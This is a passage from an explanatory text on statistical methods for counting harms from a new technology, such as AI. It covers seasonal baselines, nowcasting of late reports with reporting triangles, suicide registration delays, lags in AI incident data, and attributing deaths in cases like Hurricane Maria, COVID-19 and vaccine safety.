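Choosing a seasonal baseline is harder when the event under study changes the seasonal pattern. Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and indirect mortality impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 1,065,200 excess deaths in the United States between March 2020 and January 2022, using a seasonal baseline without influenza. People met less during the pandemic, which reduced the spread of other infections. Including ordinary influenza in the baseline would therefore subtract the influenza deaths avoided from the COVID-19 deaths. The resulting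 estimate would be right for the pandemic's net toll but too low for the number of people the virus killed.

### Season and growth in a young technology

Seasonal adjustment methods need several years of data. Death records cover that long, but a new technology's records of users and incidents begin at its launch. Suppose a new system has 100 incidents in August and 130 in September. The rise could come from 30% underlying growth, or from 5% underlying growth combined with a 24% seasonal increase. One year of data can't separate the two explanations because it contains only one September.

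If the next September brings 234 incidents, the count has risen by 80% in a year, or about 5% a month. The regression would then estimate the seasonal part of the first September's rise at 24%. But this assumes steady growth. If use grew by 15% a month that first autumn and more slowly later, the seasonal increase was only 13%. With less than two years of data, most months of the year appear only once, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the growth.

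Comparing the two Septembers removes the effect of the season but not the effect of a year's growth in adoption. If the number of users also grew by 80%, the harm per user hasn't changed.

Growth can also hide a seasonal pattern, so a new product without a summer dip may still be seasonal. In July 2023, the AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that use of apps for work or school dips in summer only once the apps are mature, because rapid adoption outweighs the dip before then. If use is growing by 12% a month, a 10% seasonal drop leaves it almost flat. Once growth has slowed to 1% a month, the same seasonal drop makes use fall by about 9%.

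Forecasts based only on recent weeks don't account for season. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* tested several alarm methods on 7.5 years of data from Ethiopia. Those that used only very recent data detected most outbreaks but also raised many false alarms, because they couldn't distinguish outbreaks from seasonal rises. England lacked past years of data for COVID-19, so Simms and colleagues replaced the five-year record with 42 days and the seasonal term with one for the day of the week. This let local teams see sudden rises, but 42 days is too short to show a yearly pattern.

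A better solution, which doesn't need a second year of data, is to compare places whose calendars differ. Anthropic (2026), in its March report on the use of its chatbot Claude, found that coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. Winter holidays in some countries could have contributed to the fall, but so could a wave of new, more casual users. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the report put the fall at 12 percentage points in countries where students were on holiday and 5 points where they were not. If other changes affected both groups equally, the holidays account for the difference of 7 points.

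### When people use AI

The clearest evidence of seasonal use comes from education. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that US messages to ChatGPT about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and stay above 180 million in summer. They also rise on Sunday evenings. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the complete chat histories of 36 US undergraduates, who used ChatGPT less during spring break, the summer of 2023 and the December holidays. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) found that US searches for ChatGPT in Google's science category also followed the academic calendar in 2024–25.

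Widely reported figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, are weaker evidence. Sherwood News (2025) reported that OpenAI's models processed 97.4 billion tokens (small chunks of text) through OpenRouter on 27 May 2025, during final exams, and an average of 36.7 billion a day in June. The comparison is between a single peak day and a monthly average. OpenRouter also mainly serves developers (more than 5 million, according to Aubakirova and Midha's *State of AI*, 2025), so its traffic may not follow that of ordinary ChatGPT users.

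AI use varies with the working week and with deadlines. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that work-related requests to Claude fall at weekends. Students at one university used an AI study assistant most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays, according to *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026). Tax-related requests on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, were eight times their typical May level, according to a second-hand account of Anthropic's findings by Noqta (2026).

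No published study seems to have measured a seasonal pattern in AI-attributed fraud or suicide, though tax fraud committed with AI might well cluster around filing deadlines. Mengesha and colleagues found two cases for 2024 and six for 2025, which are too few to show a seasonal pattern. Total suicides have a long enough record for a seasonal baseline, but estimates of excess suicides based on it are imprecise. For March 2020 to December 2021, Lee and colleagues estimated 3,000 excess suicides in the United States, with an interval from −7,000 to 13,100. Even 1,000 additional suicides caused by a technology over those 22 months would have gone unnoticed.

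### A September rise that use explains

Even without a known season in the harm, an analyst can allow for the season in use. Suppose a chatbot popular with students has this record:

| Month | Conversations (millions) | Recorded incidents | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 30 | 58 | 1.9 |
| August | 35 | 73 | 2.1 |
| September | 60 | 121 | 2.0 |

Incidents rise by 66% from August to September, but conversations rise by 71%, so the number of incidents per conversation falls slightly. At August's rate, September's 60 million conversations would have produced 125 incidents, compared with the 121 recorded.

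Dividing by total use works only if the additional conversations are as risky as the others. Suppose homework accounts for 5 million conversations in August and 30 million in September, and homework conversations never cause an incident. The other conversations number 30 million in both months, so the expected count for September is still 73. Dividing by total use would hide the 48 unexplained incidents above that count.

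Dividing by exposure can also create a false rise. Simms and colleagues first included the number of COVID-19 tests as an offset. In March 2021, English secondary schools began testing pupils regularly, and the number of tests jumped. When testing fell about a week later, the share of positive tests rose, and the system rated more areas red. The team removed the offset and used case numbers alone.

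### Month lengths, weekdays and new models

March has 31 days and February usually has 28, so at a constant daily rate March will have almost 11% more incidents. Dividing each count by the number of days in the month fixes this. Dividing by a monthly exposure total, such as the number of conversations that month, already accounts for the month's length.

Months of equal length can contain different numbers of working days. July 2026 had 23 weekdays and August had 21. If a workplace tool causes 10 incidents on each weekday and 4 on each weekend day, July will have 262 incidents and August 250, a fall of almost 5% even though the daily rates haven't changed. Weekly totals avoid this problem, but public holidays still affect them. For England and Wales, *Estimating the burden of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* added separate terms for weeks 1, 22 and 52, when holidays delay the registration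 of deaths.

A yearly seasonal pattern can't capture calendar effects that don't recur. From 25 to 31 December, Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025) doubled usage limits for individual subscribers. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) did the same for two weeks, but only outside peak hours. Either offer could have increased use, but we can't infer the size of the increase from the higher limit.

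New model releases are the hardest to adjust for. TechRadar (2025) linked a rise in OpenAI's OpenRouter traffic that September to both the return to school and one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and data from a single September can't separate the two. A release can also bring in users, change the harm rate and attract journalists all at once. It is safer to count the additional use as exposure and leave the release itself out of the baseline. Subtracting a term for the weeks after each release, as for a public holiday, would also remove any harm the new model caused.

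## Correcting for late reports

The latest monthly counts are usually incomplete, but seasonal adjustment treats them as final. If 100 harms happen every month, a database might receive reports of 40 of them in the same month, 30 a month later, 20 the month after that and the last 10 after three months. At the end of June, it would show 100 harms for March, 90 for April, 70 for May and 40 for June, so harm would seem to have fallen by 60% since March. At the end of July, it would show 70 for June and 40 for July, and harm would again seem to have fallen by 60%, this time since April.

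*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes two ways to deal with late reports. The first is to use only the periods that are complete enough. This is safe but slow, because an analyst who insists on 90% of the reports would have to ignore May and June. The second is to estimate the final counts for recent periods from the reports received so far and the length of past delays. Such an estimate is called a nowcast.

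### The reporting triangle

To make a nowcast, the analyst first sorts the reports by the month of the harm and by how late they arrived. At the end of June, the example looks like this:

| Month of harm | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| April | 40 | 30 | 20 | ? | 90 |
| May | 40 | 30 | ? | ? | 70 |
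| June | 40 | ? | ? | ? | 40 |

Statisticians call the filled cells the reporting triangle. The question marks stand for harms that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) calls these missing cells the run-off triangle, a term from insurance, where companies have to set money aside for claims they haven't received. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes a nowcast as completing the triangle into a square.

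Each row adds up to a count by event date. The diagonal from June's 40 up to March's 10 contains the reports that arrived in June and adds up to a count by report date. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* (2020) sets out both sums for COVID-19 infections. The June diagonal is 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 100, which matches the number of harms that occurred in June only because the monthly number is constant. If harms had doubled to 200 a month from June onwards, June's reports would have risen only to 140, and the count by report date would not have reached 200 until September.

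The correction for the rows follows from one line:

**expected count so far = final count × share of reports expected so far**

Dividing each month's count by its share therefore estimates the final count. April (90 ÷ 0.9), May (70 ÷ 0.7) and June (40 ÷ 0.4) all come to 100, so the false decline disappears.

The result is an estimate of how many harms the database will eventually contain. It doesn't include harms that nobody ever reports.

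### Measuring the lag

The obvious way to estimate the shares, pooling all the reports in the triangle, makes the lags look too short. Of the 300 reports, 160 arrived in the month of the harm, which gives a first-month share of 53% instead of the true 40%. The average lag comes out at 0.67 months instead of 1 month. Dividing June's 40 reports by 0.53 gives 75, so the analyst would still see a fall of a quarter when there had been no fall.

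The lags look too short because the late reports of recent harms haven't arrived yet. A harm from June can only be in the data at the end of June if someone reported it quickly. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) distinguishes this problem from right censoring. A hospital measuring how long patients stay has a record of everyone still in bed, so it can mark those stays as unfinished (censored), whereas a database has no record of a harm that nobody has reported.

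One solution is to measure lags only on months old enough to be complete. In the triangle, that leaves only March, which gives the right share but would be too little data to rely on if the numbers varied. Insurers use the chain-ladder method, which also uses the incomplete rows. It compares each column with the next, using only the months for which both figures are known. March, April and May had 120 reports between them at the end of their first months and 210 a month later, a ratio of 0.571. March and April went from 140 to 180 over the next month (0.778), and March went from 90 to 100 over the month after that (0.9). Multiplying the three ratios gives 0.4, the correct first-month share.

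Growth causes a related error, which *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* calls dynamical bias. Suppose harms double every month, from 100 in March to 800 in June, and the analyst measures the lag of every report that arrives in June. There are 320 reports of June harms, 120 of May harms, 40 of April harms and 10 of March harms. In this batch, 65% of reports arrived in the month of the harm, and the average lag is 0.47 months. Reporting looks faster than it is only because there are more recent harms to report. When harms are falling, lags look too long. Harm counts tend to grow for young technologies, so an analyst who works from the latest batch of reports will usually underestimate the lag and undercorrect.

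### A nowcast with an interval

Dividing by a share gives a single number. To get an interval, the analyst needs a model of how the cells vary by chance, and the usual one is

**expected reports in a cell = λ × p**

where λ (lambda) is the expected number of harms in that month and p is the probability that a report arrives with that particular delay. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) describes this structure for weekly COVID-19 deaths, and says that it has worked well for dengue and influenza.

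If harms occur independently and the shares are known exactly, the standard deviation of the nowcast is roughly √(N(1 − F)/F), where N is the nowcast and F is the share expected so far. For June this is √(100 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 12, and for the four months together:

| Month | Reports so far | Share expected | Nowcast | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 100% | 100 | complete |
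| April | 90 | 90% | 100 | 93 to 107 |
| May | 70 | 70% | 100 | 87 to 113 |
| June | 40 | 40% | 100 | 76 to 124 |

The nowcast is much less reliable when counts are small. With 4 reports in June instead of 40, it is 10, and the interval runs from about 4 to 19. With no reports, the nowcast is zero whatever the share is, but if five harms had occurred in June, there would still be an 8% chance that none of the reports had arrived. This matters for AI because many kinds of AI incident have no entries in most months.

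The formula also leaves out the uncertainty in the shares. If the first-month share could be between 35% and 45%, the June nowcast could be between 89 and 114, even before accounting for chance. Most nowcasting software therefore estimates the λs and the ps together, fills in the empty cells at random thousands of times, and takes the interval from the spread of the totals.

Most models also assume that λ changes smoothly. The mpox nowcast, for example, assumes that daily events grow or shrink exponentially. The estimate for the latest period then combines the few reports that have arrived with the trend from earlier periods, which narrows the interval and gives a sensible estimate for a month with no reports. However, the estimate will be slow to reflect a sudden change, which may be what the analyst is looking for.

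### When reporting speeds up or stalls

These corrections assume that reporting delays stay the same. Suppose the database introduces an online form in June, so that 60% of harms reach it in their first month instead of 40%. If there are still 100 harms, the database shows 60 of them at the end of June. The analyst divides by 0.4 and gets a nowcast of 150, with an interval of about 121 to 179, which excludes the true figure.

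June's count alone can't show whether harm rose or reporting became faster, because 60 reports could be 40% of 150 harms or 60% of 100. An analyst can tell the two apart from the July reports. If there were 150 harms in June, about 45 more reports of them should arrive in July. If there were 100 and reporting only became faster, 40 reports are still to come, and perhaps 20 of them will arrive in July. So an analyst who sees a jump in a nowcast and can wait another month should probably do so.

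*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* handles changing delays by fitting the model only to a recent window, so the estimated lag reflects current practice rather than the whole outbreak. A short window adapts quickly but contains few reports, and it can't correct for a change that began this month. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* warns that the simple λ × p structure can fail when the delays themselves are changing, as they did during COVID-19.

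Reporting can also stall. If the database's staff enter nothing in June, the counts at the end of the month are 90 for March, 70 for April, 40 for May and 0 for June. Dividing by the usual shares gives 90, 78, 57 and 0, a steep decline caused entirely by the pause in data entry. In July the staff clear the backlog. The counts by event date return to normal, while a chart by report date shows 0 for June and 200 for July. Because the backlogged reports arrived unusually late, an analyst who includes them when measuring the lag will overcorrect the following months.

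Counting reports by report date helps detect interruptions in reporting, although it doesn't show reliably when harms happened. A month with almost no incoming reports of any age suggests that reporting stalled, while many old reports arriving in the same month suggest that a backlog was cleared.

### Deaths that wait for an inquest

Death registration is the best-documented case of reporting lag, and it shows how much the lag can vary within one dataset. In England and Wales, the law requires someone to register a death within five days unless a coroner is investigating it. The UK's Office for National Statistics reports in *Impact of registration delays on mortality statistics in England and Wales* (2024) that the median delay for deaths registered in 2022 was 7 days, and that only 1.1% of registrations came more than a year after the death. Correcting total deaths for late reports therefore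 makes little difference except in the most recent few weeks.

Registration takes longer for the deaths that someone studying a new technology may care about most. The median delay was 26 days for deaths certified by a coroner, up from 8 days in 2012, and 225 days for drug-related deaths, up from 192 days two years earlier. Suicides also take months to register, because a coroner certifies every one and nobody can register the death until the inquest is over. ONS found that 38.7% of the suicides registered in 2024 had occurred that year, compared with 67% in 2002. It takes 18 to 24 months to register about 90% of the suicides that occur in a year.

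The annual headline figures nevertheless count suicides by year of registration, and people misread them. Only 39% of the 6,069 suicides registered in England and Wales in 2023 happened that year, as Jersey Evening Post's *Fact check* pointed out after claims that suicides had reached their highest level in more than two decades. The rise could mean more suicides, coroners catching up with old cases, or both. The Royal Statistical Society says that inquest delays seriously confound calendar-year trends in suicides and drug-related deaths, and it has long campaigned to change the law that allows registration to wait for the inquest.

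If a new technology increases suicides, the delay in registering deaths makes the increase look smaller at first. ONS (2026) counted 2,698 suicides registered in England in the first half of 2026, of which 487 (18.1%) had occurred that year. If a chatbot launched on 1 January had increased suicides by 10% from its first day, registrations in those six months would have been only about 1.8% higher.

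Changes in the speed of inquests also create false trends. The median delay in registering suicides in England fell from 209 days in the second quarter of 2024 to 184 days a year later, according to the ONS. If the delay had fallen by 25 days for every case, registrations over that year would have been about 7% higher with no additional deaths, because they would have included 25 extra days' worth of suicides.

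Counting by date of death avoids this problem but requires a correction for missing cases. The correction is to divide the year's recorded deaths by the share of that year's deaths that coroners have dealt with so far. The 38.7% is a different share, the proportion of one year's registrations that were recent deaths, and the two are equal only when deaths and delays are both steady. Suppose there are 5,000 suicides every year, and each year registrars record 2,000 of that year's suicides and normally 3,000 from earlier years. Both shares are then 40%. If coroners clear 500 extra old cases, registrations rise to 5,500 and recent deaths fall to 36% of registrations, although 40% of the year's deaths are still on record. An analyst who divides 2,000 by that lower share gets 5,500 suicides, 10% too many.

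A shift between fast and slow reporting routes can cause a similar error. *Coroners statistics 2025* records that deaths reported to coroners fell by 15% that year, and that their share of all registered deaths fell from about 31% to 26%. If, say, 90% of ordinary deaths but only 30% of those reported to coroners reached the register within two weeks, the shift alone would raise the two-week share from 71% to 74%. A correction based on the old share would then overstate total deaths by about 4%. Correcting each route separately and adding the results avoids this error.

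ONS asked users in 2025 which date its suicide statistics should use. Of 93 respondents, 46 wanted both, 26 preferred the date of death and 21 preferred the date of registration. ONS now presents both, and planned to start adjusting for unregistered suicides in its autumn 2026 release. Some respondents had suggested modelling these deaths, and noted that the model would have to allow for delays that vary by region and over time. Mais (2025) points out in *How suicide statistics are changing* that the standard of proof for recording a death as suicide also changed in 2018. A lag correction cannot account for that change, because it affects which deaths are counted.

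England also has a faster series, which doesn't wait for inquests. *Near to real time suspected suicide surveillance (nRTSSS) for England* tracks deaths that the police suspect were suicides, to give early warning of changes in the trend. Without inquest findings, it will include some deaths that coroners later attribute to other causes. An analyst could use it to check a nowcast. If the nowcast jumps and the police series doesn't, faster registration is a likelier explanation than more suicides.

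### How late AI incidents arrive

Much less evidence is available for AI. Abraham and colleagues found such different reporting lags for driverless cars and deepfakes that a single correction for the whole AI Incident Database would be wrong for both.

For driverless cars, the researchers had 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. They fitted a lognormal curve to the reporting lags, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve, and reported its two parameters as 2.84 and 2.59. These are almost certainly the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the lag in days. The researchers don't give the unit, but their appendix defines the lag as the report date minus the incident date, and they state their other lags in days. If so, the median lag is e^2.84, or about 17 days, and about 59% of incidents are on record within 30 days and 88% within a year.

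A lognormal curve with these parameters has a mean of about 490 days, well above the measured mean of 170, because a few extremely long lags pull it up. However, the researchers discarded lags of more than five years, and cutting the curve off there reduces its mean to about 110 days. The measured mean lies between the two, so days are a plausible unit. The unit cannot be months, because the median lag would then be 17 months.

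At the end of a month, an incident from the 1st has had 30 days to reach the database, while one from the 30th has had almost none. Averaging the curve over the month gives a reported share of about 44%, and the latest month's count should be divided by this rather than by the 59%. Four recorded incidents would then imply about nine in the end, instead of about seven.

The researchers correct the last six months of driverless-car data because, they report, 95% of the observed lags are shorter than that, but the fitted curve implies only 82%. A month whose incidents are all about six months old would need its count raised by 5% under the first figure and 22% under the second. With 75 incidents, it is hard to tell which figure is closer to the truth, so an analyst who needs the correction should try both.

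Deepfake incidents seem to arrive much faster:

| | Driverless cars, 2014–2025 | Deepfakes, after 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Median lag | about 17 days (fitted curve) | 1 day |
| Mean lag | 170 days | 17 days |
| On record within four months | about 78% (fitted curve) | 97.7% |

Right truncation probably explains part of this. The researchers used a copy of the database from October 2025, and their monthly averages imply that about 106 of the roughly 280 deepfake incidents since March 2022 took place in the last eight months of the series. None of those 106 could have been reported much more than eight months after it happened, because a later report would not have arrived yet. Growth in incidents makes the problem worse, because it increases the share of recent incidents, which have had the least time to accumulate late reports.

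The median is harder to shift than the mean, though. At least half of the recorded incidents had a lag of a day or less. For the true share to be as low as a quarter, there would have to be as many incidents still unrecorded as recorded. That seems unlikely for incidents from 2022 and 2023, which had almost two years or more to reach the database. So truncation may well have made the 17-day mean and the 97.7% too favourable, but I wouldn't expect it to be the main reason the median is only one day.

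The comparison with earlier years exaggerates the change as well. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often had lags of several years because people discovered them in retrospect. In a 2025 copy of the database, an incident from 2018 could have a lag of seven years, but one from 2024 could only have a lag of less than two. A fair comparison would count only lags below the same limit, such as one year, in both periods.

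The way dates are recorded may also make the measured lag too short. If an editor doesn't know when a fake video first circulated and enters the date of the first article instead, the measured lag will be close to zero, however long the real delay was. And if the report date is the day an article appeared, the lag omits the time until an editor added the incident to the database, which a correction needs to include. To find out how much truncation matters, someone could recalculate the median lag for incidents from 2022 and 2023 alone, using the dates of entry.

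Abraham and colleagues correct the last four months of their deepfake series, multiplying the latest month's count by at most five. With a median lag of one day, about half of that month's incidents should already be on record, and a factor of about two would be enough. They acknowledge that if some lags are longer than they assumed, the capped correction will leave recent counts too low, which could be mistaken for a real decline. They also suggest that future models let the lag change over time, since new editorial practices or reporting rules could alter it. Incidents that AI developers disclose themselves may have different lags, and need their own reporting triangle.

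### Storing and plotting the counts

A chart of harms should use event dates and mark the months that are still incomplete. One way is to draw the reports so far as solid bars, put the nowcast and its interval above them, and shade every month with less than 90% of its expected reports. In the worked example, the shading covers two months. On the reporting curve for driverless cars, an incident takes about 16 months to reach a 90% chance of being on record, so most of the last year and a half would be shaded, which accurately reflects how little is known about recent incidents.

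Correcting for late reports requires knowing when each report arrived, and many databases overwrite their old contents. The analyst should therefore save a dated copy of the dataset, called a data vintage, at regular intervals. An entry date on every record is almost as good, but it doesn't preserve deletions or changes. Editors merge duplicates and reclassify cases, so a count can go down as well as up. Summary figures can change too. ONS first gave the median suicide delay for the second quarter of 2025 as 184 days, and a year later as 186.

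Vintages also let the analyst compare months without estimating the lag. May's count was 40 at the end of May, the same as June's at the end of June, so there is no sign of a fall, even though May's count has since risen to 70. This comparison still assumes that the speed of reporting hasn't changed.

Old nowcasts are also worth keeping, because the analyst can back-test them, as with a baseline, once the final counts are in. If a quarter of the final counts fall outside their 95% intervals, the lag is probably less stable than the analyst assumed, and the next interval should be wider.

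## Deciding which harms the technology caused

Correcting for late reports gives the number of cases a database will eventually contain, but some of those cases would have happened without the technology. One way to separate them is to examine each case and judge whether the technology caused it. The other is to compare a population with its baseline, or users with non-users, and infer how many extra harms occurred. The two approaches can give very different answers even when both are done carefully.

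### Sixty-four deaths or several thousand

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and in early December the official death count was 64. Officials had counted the deaths case by case. The island's Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every disaster-related death, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending a medical examiner to it. US guidelines also count indirect deaths, such as that of a patient who loses access to necessary treatment. But *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués et al., 2018) points out that the death certificate may record only the patient's chronic illness.

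Researchers surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households about who had died, instead of relying on death certificates. Of the 9,522 people in those households, 38 had died between the hurricane and the end of the year, an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people. That rate is 62% above the official one for the same period of 2016. For the whole island, it implies 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95% interval from 793 to 8,498.

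The interval is wide because each death in the sample represents about 320 on the island. Chance could easily have moved the count of 38 deaths by 12 in either direction, which would change the estimate by about 3,850. The Harvard FXB Center (2018) said that only a larger sample would narrow the interval. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left to answer for them. When the researchers assumed that people living alone had died at their 2016 rate, the estimate rose to 5,740.

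Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico*, used registered deaths from all causes instead. They projected the expected number from the years 2010–2017, allowing for season, trend, age and sex, and did so for two different populations:

| Method | Period | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official case-by-case count | to early December 2017 | 64 | none |
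| Household survey | 20 September–31 December 2017 | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 |
| Household survey, adjusted for people living alone | 20 September–31 December 2017 | 5,740 | 1,506 to 9,889 |
| Registered deaths, census population | September 2017–February 2018 | 1,191 | 836 to 1,544 |
| Registered deaths, allowing for people who left | September 2017–February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |

The last two rows use the same deaths. If many residents have left the island, the baseline of expected deaths falls and the excess grows. The researchers preferred 2,975 for this reason. Its interval doesn't overlap with the one for the census population, because neither interval includes the uncertainty about how many people left.

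Santos-Burgoa told GW Today, his university's news service, that the Harvard survey's figure was higher because it didn't account accurately for household size. But his study's estimate of 2,975 is well inside the survey's confidence interval, so the two studies hardly conflict. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* cites a review of all the estimates, which put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 by early spring. If that range is right, the official count included about 2% of the deaths.

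The same could happen with a technology whose harms look like ordinary misfortune. If scheduling software delays cancer appointments, the patients who die as a result will have cancer on their death certificates, so reviewers won't know there is a case to examine.

### Dying with a virus and dying from it

Case counts can also be too high, especially when a large part of the population is exposed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Denmark automatically counted every death within 30 days of a positive test as a COVID-19 death. By mid-February 2022, 22% of Danes had tested positive in the previous 30 days, so a person who died of a stroke that month could easily have had a recent positive test.

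Friis, Martin-Bertelsen and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 mortality attenuated during widespread Omicron transmission, Denmark, 2020 to 2022*, estimated how many of these deaths were coincidences. They assumed that people who die of something unrelated are as likely as anyone else to have tested positive. This gives:

**deaths caused = (C − P × D) ÷ (1 − P)**

The estimated number of deaths the virus caused is (C − P × D) ÷ (1 − P), where C is the number of deaths after a recent positive test, D is all deaths, and P is the share of the population with a recent positive test. Suppose 1,000 people die, 300 of them after a recent positive test, and P is 20%. The virus then caused (300 − 200) ÷ 0.8 = 125 deaths. The other 875 deaths had other causes, and 20% of them, or 175, came after a positive test by coincidence. Subtracting 200 from 300 without the division would give only 100, because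 the 200 is 20% of all deaths, including those the virus caused.

The researchers did this separately for each age group and found that coincidences rose from 10–20% of the counted deaths to around 40% after Omicron arrived. Excess mortality, which doesn't depend on tests, showed no peak to match the one in the 30-day count. The formula will attribute too many deaths to the virus if dying people are more likely to get a test than everyone else, and hospitals often test the patients they admit.

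The count also depends on how long after a positive test a death can still be attributed to the disease. England first set no limit, so a person who recovered in April and died of a heart attack in July was counted as a COVID-19 death. In August 2020 it switched to a 28-day limit. *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths* (Heneghan and Oke, 2020) reports that the total fell from 42,072 to 36,695, and the count for July fell from 2,086 to 574. The old rule had become less accurate every month, as more people recovered but would still be counted whenever they died. But a time limit also excludes people who die of the disease after the limit has passed. The UK government said at the time that 88% of the deaths had occurred within 28 days.

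Reading each patient's records is slower but still requires a rule. Doctors who reviewed 530 registered COVID-19 deaths in Athens hospitals attributed 290 of them to the disease, according to *Deaths “due to” COVID-19 and deaths “with” COVID-19*. In the Netherlands, Harteloh (2025), in *COVID-19 as cause of death*, applied different coding rules to the same 51,288 death certificates that mentioned the disease:

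| Rule | Share attributed to COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| The WHO's special instruction for the pandemic | 94% |
| COVID-19 began the chain of events that led to death | 76% |
| As above, but certain other illnesses on the certificate take priority | 49% |
| COVID-19 is the only cause on the certificate | 33% |

These rules give different results mostly for people who were already ill. Suppose a patient with advanced dementia catches the virus and dies, and removing either condition would have prevented the death that month. Both are causes, so an analyst who adds deaths due to dementia to deaths due to the virus will count this death twice. The same problem arises when a driver is drunk and the car's software also fails. Analysts therefore need to state how they count cases with shared causes.

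Since each approach is imperfect, some researchers report both. Azofeifa, Valencia and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating and Characterizing COVID-19 Deaths, Puerto Rico, March–July 2020*, used confirmed and probable deaths as a lower bound and excess deaths as an upper bound. This range is useful, but the true number could fall outside it. The case count can include deaths the virus didn't cause, and the excess can be too small if staying at home prevented deaths from other causes.

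### One sixth of which cases?

Comparisons between users and non-users usually give a relative risk (RR), which is the risk among users divided by the risk they would have had without the technology. The share of users' cases that the technology accounts for is then the attributable fraction among the exposed:

**attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR**

If users have 120 injuries and would otherwise have had 100, the relative risk is 1.2 and the attributable fraction is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or one sixth, so 20 of the 120 injuries are extra. This calculation assumes that users and non-users are alike in other respects, or that the analyst has adjusted for the differences. The fraction among all cases, including those of non-users, is smaller. It is about 3% if 15% of the population use the technology and the two groups are otherwise alike.

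The comparison doesn't show which 20 of the 120 injuries the technology caused. If the cases look the same, a reviewer can only give each a one-in-six chance of being one of the 20. A reviewer asked whether the technology more likely than not caused a given injury should therefore say no every time, and the total would be zero. If the RR were 2.5, with 250 injuries against a baseline of 100, the chance would be 60%. The reviewer would then say yes every time and attribute all 250 injuries to a technology that had added 150. Adding up the probabilities avoids both errors, but a review that records only yes or no can't do this.

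Courts have to give a yes-or-no answer, and a relative risk (RR) above 2 corresponds to a probability of causation above 50%. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, accepts this reasoning for a typical claimant. But it stresses that the probability calculated from the RR is only a lower bound on the probability of causation, so an RR below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely.

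The attributable fraction is a lower bound on the share of harms a technology caused, because the technology can bring forward a harm that would have happened later anyway. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count this as causation, but the attributable fraction misses much of it. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example of two exposed people, each with an unexposed twin. The exposure kills one person early, and her twin dies later but before the study ends. The other person and his twin both survive. The exposed and unexposed groups each have one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, although the exposure caused the only death in the exposed group.

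A technology may also prevent some harms. The 20 extra injuries could be 50 that it caused minus 30 that it prevented. Population comparisons measure this net effect, while case reviews can detect only the injuries it caused, because nobody files a report about an injury that didn't happen. The lower-bound argument assumes that the technology prevents no injuries.

### Counting coincidences in advance

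Vaccine regulators routinely face the problem of coincidence, because a mass campaign vaccinates millions of people in a few weeks and some will fall ill soon afterwards whatever is in the syringe. They work out how many such cases to expect:

**expected coincidences = people vaccinated × background rate × length of the window**

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, after many countries had begun mass vaccination, Black and colleagues (2009) estimated in *The Lancet* how often several conditions would follow vaccination by coincidence. If 10 million people in the UK were vaccinated, about 21.5 would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, and 5.75 would die suddenly within six weeks. Among every million pregnant women vaccinated, 397 would have a miscarriage within one day. Without these figures, a few hundred miscarriages the day after vaccination would look like serious harm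 from the vaccine.

The regulator then compares the observed number with the expected one. If doctors report 25 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome when 21.5 are expected, chance easily explains the difference, but if they report 45, the regulator should investigate. Because reporting is incomplete, though, 25 reports could mean 50 cases. A count below the expected number is reassuring only if the regulator knows that most cases get reported.

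A short window makes real harms easier to detect. If the vaccine caused 20 cases, all within six weeks, that window would contain about 41 cases instead of 21.5, a difference of more than four standard deviations. Over a whole year, the background would be about 187 cases, and 20 more would be only 1.5 standard deviations above it. However, a window that is too short excludes harms that take longer to appear.

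The method needs a known number of exposed people, a background rate for people like them, and a plausible time limit. Most digital technologies have no such time limit. People use them for months or years, so there is no single day, like the day of an injection, from which to count six weeks.

### A case definition for an illness with no code

Sometimes existing records have no category for the harm. In the summer of 2019, doctors in Illinois and Wisconsin treated a cluster of mostly young people with severe lung injuries who had all used e-cigarettes. Hospitals had no diagnostic code for the illness, so nobody could look up how common it was. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and state health departments had to write a case definition before they could count cases.

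In a confirmed case, the patient had vaped in the 90 days before symptoms began, had abnormal lung images, had tested negative for infection and had no other plausible diagnosis. A case could still count as probable if the patient had an infection or incomplete tests, provided the patient's doctors believed infection was not the only cause. By 18 February 2020, health departments had reported 2,807 hospitalised cases or deaths to the CDC, including 68 confirmed deaths.

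Each part of the definition affected this number. Shortening the 90-day window would have excluded some patients, and counting people who never went to hospital would have added others. The requirement to rule out other diagnoses kept out most cases of pneumonia unrelated to vaping, but it could also have excluded someone who had both influenza and a vaping injury.

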